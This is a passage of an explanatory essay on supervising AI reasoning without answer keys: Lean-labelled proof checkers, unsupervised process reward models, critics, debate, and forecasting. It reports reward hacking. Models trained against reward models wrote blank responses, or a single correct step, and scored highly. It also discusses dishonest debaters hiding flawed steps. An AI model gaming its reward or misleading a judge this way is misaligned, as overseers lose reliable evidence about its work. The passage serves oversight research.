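The first row is the weakest evidence, because its proofs came from the same method and the same Claude models as the training data. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which consist of hard competition problems, are better evidence. ProcessBench favours the checker trained on human labels, because its short solutions are much like those in PRM800K. It also doesn't count a harmless missing justification as an error, whereas Lean does.

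The experiment can't show that Lean was responsible for the gains, because the two training sets contain different kinds of mathematics. A checker trained on proofs may be better at judging proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that, to find out, they would have to train on the same proofs with labels from a model judge.

They also had Claude Opus 5 check the proofs without seeing the labels. Before the final filtering, it disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those 20 had failed because of the Lean code, so the team removed the types of failure where this was most common. In the two largest types that remained, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Opus 5 also misses some errors. In one proof about 1,985 numbers, it accepted a step that asserted a count without justifying it, and flagged the next step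 instead. Still, it makes sense that Opus 5 disputed more of the "incorrect" labels, because Lean accepting a step is very strong evidence that the step is valid, whereas a rejection may only mean that the model wrote bad code.

The trained checker was little help in choosing among proofs. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Large commercial models without special training also scored much higher than the checker on IMO-GradingBench, between 80.7% and 85.4%. The method is useful because it still supplies labels when proofs become too hard for people to mark.

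*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe it, uses a learned proof verifier to train models that write proofs in ordinary language. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the verifier supplies the reward. As the prover stops making the mistakes that the verifier catches, the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that the verifier misses. The verifier then needs new training on labeled proofs from the improved prover. If the labels come only from the verifier, it will keep missing the same kinds of mistakes. Lean could supply labels that depend much less on either model's judgment, at least for proofs that the prover can also write as code.

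### Agreement among answers

Outside mathematics there is often no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, and a supervisor may have only the model's own output to go on. The supervisor can have the model answer several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is right 68% of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more attempts lowers that further.

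Agreement therefore shows how stable an answer is, and is good evidence of correctness only on questions the model usually gets right. In the trial example, five attempts that start from the same paragraph may all assume two arms. If the model selects a paragraph separately for each attempt, some attempts may find the third arm, and the supervisor can use the disagreement to see where to look. Disagreement is often more useful than agreement because it proves that at least one attempt is wrong.

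### A checker trained without labels or answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, went further and trained a process reward model (PRM) from a model's own judgements. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure how likely the model thinks each sign is. The score for the claim that step *j* is the first wrong one is

log(probability of a minus after step *j*) + the sum of log(probability of a plus) over all earlier steps.

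Suppose that in the trial example, the model's probability for a plus is 0.95 after step 1, 0.6 after step 2, and 0.9 after each of the last two steps. Without the logarithms, the score for step 2 being the first error is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The score for there being no error is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.46, which is higher, so the model accepts the trace.

To improve on this, Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 traces together, with the proposed labels for earlier traces included in the model's context. If one of those labels marks an invented number as wrong, the model may become less likely to label "two arms" as correct. If the probability of a plus after step 2 falls to 0.4, the score for an error there rises to 0.57 and the score for no error falls to 0.31. They then train a PRM to favour the labels with the highest joint scores.

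Joint scoring can give a high score to a set of labels that is consistent but wrong. The model gave high scores to labelling every trace as sound, and also to labelling every first step as wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the labels in a batch are of these two kinds. But if a model is right 90% of the time, the true labels would trigger that penalty. Gadetsky and colleagues also took their training traces from PRM800K, for which Lightman and colleagues had used an answer key to select many convincing wrong answers. The method has not yet been shown to work on traces that weren't selected this way.

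On ProcessBench, the trained PRM did better than the same model judging one trace at a time. It found the exact first error in 44% of flawed school-maths solutions, against 37% for the untrained model, and passed 89% of sound ones, against 75%. On the hardest problems it found 34% of errors, against 19%, but passed only 48% of sound solutions, far too few for live monitoring.

It was about as good at selecting answers as PRMs trained with labels. When choosing among eight solutions, it was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a version of the same PRM trained on human labels and 69.1% for a perfect selector. With 256 solutions from a very small model, it beat majority voting by up to 6.9 percentage points, but voting was hard to beat with larger models.

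### When every step is right and the answer never comes

A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained with the PRM as its only reward averaged 47.3% on three tests, compared with 43.2% when the reward came from checking answers. The larger maths model collapsed within 50 rounds when its reward came from the PRM trained on human labels. Models trained against that PRM typically ended up writing blank or nearly blank responses, which it scored highly.

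Training against the unsupervised PRM also went wrong for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B. After about 100 rounds, it began to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the least whole number *x* for which 2|*x*| + 7 < 17, it wrote that it would start by isolating the absolute value, restated the inequality, and ended there. The PRM gave this response a score of 0.97. The step is correct, so a checker that judges only the correctness of each step would not penalize the response for leaving the problem unsolved.

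To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another with the ordinary supervised method, using labels from the unsupervised PRM. The blank responses did not return, but the model now put its whole solution into a single step. The difference therefore seems to come more from the labels than from the training method.

A trainer could catch both failures without an answer key. Response length dropped sharply when the failures began, and a simple program can reject a response that doesn't give an answer. It would be much harder to notice if a model wrote complete, plausible solutions that were wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues tested their models on problems with known answers, which is how they knew the models had improved.

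### Rubrics, critics and debate

A supervisor can use a rubric without knowing the correct answer if the criteria describe how the work should proceed. For example, a rubric for trial reports might require the trace to quote the paper for the number of arms and to count withdrawals only from the correct arm. The supervisor can check each item separately, but the rubric covers only the mistakes its author thought of. In the maths study by Mang and colleagues, some solutions that received full marks still had invalid reasoning.

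A model critic can look for problems that nobody listed in advance. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, including a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. A critique is more useful than a verdict alone because it gives the supervisor a specific objection to check. If the critic finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, especially if the critic has the same information and tendencies as the model it is judging.

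In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. In the trial example, the opponent could quote the sentence about three arms and the judge could look it up. In the experiments that Recchia and colleagues review, judges did better with a debate than with a single model arguing for one answer. Most of these experiments used reading comprehension tasks, where both debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read in full.

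Debate works less well when the truth is hard to explain. Recchia and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word of an incomplete document. A model's good guess may rest on thousands of small patterns, and another word may be easier to argue for. Training the model to win debates would then teach it to choose the word it can defend. A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long that the opponent can't point to the faulty step, even though they know the argument is wrong. A judge's decision is therefore evidence about which side argued better, and how much it reveals about the truth depends on whether the judge could check the decisive claims.

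### Medicine, law and science

Most of the evidence on checkers comes from mathematics, but Recchia and colleagues collected sound and flawed arguments from several other fields and had experts examine them. For medicine, they took 319 exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and had two clinicians judge each of its answers. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on a question. In 97 cases neither clinician chose the answer in the key, and the researchers excluded those questions from the analysis.

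The science test used 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with a sound solution and a flawed one. Experts had checked the flawed solutions and revised most of them to make the errors harder to notice. The table shows how often each checker passed sound solutions and rejected flawed ones.

| Checker | Medicine: sound passed | Medicine: flawed rejected | Science: sound passed | Science: flawed rejected |
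|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 78.1% | 55.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.2% | 78.8% | 58.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 47.8% | 65.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 23.8% | 54.2% | 68.1% |
| One clinician | 91.9% | 44.4% | not tested | not tested |

All four models were too lenient in medicine and too strict in science. A developer who set a threshold on science questions and kept it for medicine would make the models even more lenient there. The subject may not be the cause, since a model wrote the medical answers naturally while experts had polished the scientific errors. But a developer who moves a checker to new work usually changes both the subject and how the answers were produced.

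Rejecting a flawed answer is also easier than saying what is wrong with it. GPT-4o rejected 47.8% of the flawed medical answers, but its explanation matched the clinician's for only 30.2% of them. For o3-mini the figures were 78.1% and 66.2%. (A Claude model decided which explanations matched.)

Recchia and colleagues tested whether o3-mini and human experts could find the flaw in arguments about whether a piece of code was correct. Each found the flaw about 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but o3-mini found it 23.6% of the time and the experts 26.4% when the argument reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Flawed reasoning behind a right answer is therefore hard to detect outside mathematics too, though the experts may also have disagreed about what counted as the flaw.

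Models that did well in one field did not always do well in another. o3-mini was among the best checkers in medicine and programming but comparatively poor at explaining errors in legal arguments. The legal labels are also less certain, because the lawyers agreed with each other on about 80% of the sentences they judged.

Recchia and colleagues ask whether a checker trained on mathematical steps would learn something that carries over to medicine or law, but they didn't train one to find out. Until someone does, a developer who wants to use a maths-trained checker on medical reasoning should test it on medical reasoning first. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are surely better.

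### Forecasts and policy

The correct answer to a forecast will eventually be known, but often too late to help. Ought lists government policy, institutional planning and forecasts several decades ahead among the tasks where outcome data is hard or impossible to get. A model can practise forecasting 30 minutes ahead thousands of times a day, which is impossible for forecasts 30 years ahead.

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a free school-meals programme will raise children's earnings as adults. The model assigns an 80% chance to the programme keeping its funding, a 70% chance to it then improving the children's diets, and a 50% chance to better diets raising their earnings. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%.

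A supervisor can check much of this now. The model should be able to cite similar programmes for each number. Its probabilities should also be consistent, so it has made a mistake if it gives all three things a 60% chance of happening together when the last condition alone has only a 50% chance. A survey could show within a year or two whether diets have improved. The supervisor can also test the model on similar questions that resolve within months, and check whether events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good results on these questions may not carry over to longer forecasts, but if the model does badly on them, its longer forecasts deserve little trust.

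These checks would not reveal that the model had left something out. Free meals might improve attendance, and therefore earnings, even if the children's diets stay the same. The calculation leaves out that route, so 28% is too low even if all three numbers are right. The supervisor has to judge the decomposition as well as the steps. Making several independent lists of the ways the programme could work is probably more useful for this than checking the arithmetic again.

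Policy recommendations also depend on values. Two people may accept every factual step and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The trace is easier to judge if it separates claims about what will happen from claims about what matters, because evidence can settle only the first kind.

A decision-maker can also limit how much depends on a forecast that nobody can check. Ought describes a business adviser in which people first choose several actions that look good in advance, and a model trained to predict long-term results then picks one. If the model is wrong, it can at worst pick the least good of the approved actions. People may still approve a bad action, and they will miss good ones they don't understand.

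### What each purpose can still use

Without correct answers, a developer who is repairing a decomposition can't measure accuracy after each change, but can count how often a step passes an outside check, such as whether the selected text states the number of arms. The answers may also be missing only because nobody has paid for them yet. The clinicians needed 29 minutes a question, and at that rate an expert could answer 100 questions in about 48 hours. That would be enough to reveal a large improvement and to test whether the pass rate on the outside check rises and falls with accuracy.

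Not knowing the correct answer matters least for catching errors during a run, because a live checker rarely has the answer anyway. Checks against sources and calculations work well here because they need only the current step and whatever it relies on. False alarms still add up over a long run, so the system should interrupt automatically only for checks that are nearly always right, such as checking whether a quotation appears in its source.

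A reader deciding whether to trust an answer can identify its unchecked premises and treat the answer as conditional on them. For example, "90%, if the trial had two arms" is true, and the reader can see from it what to look up. To estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, the reader needs the system's record on similar questions that people later settled. That record may overstate the system's accuracy on unsettled questions, because the questions people manage to settle tend to be easier.

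Training carries the most risk because the model will learn to exploit whatever the checks miss. Labels from Lean or running code are the safest where available. If the labels come only from models, the trainer should have experts regularly read a random sample of the highest-scoring work alongside a sample from before training. Comparing the two can reveal that scores have risen without the reasoning improving, which the training checker's scores can't show.
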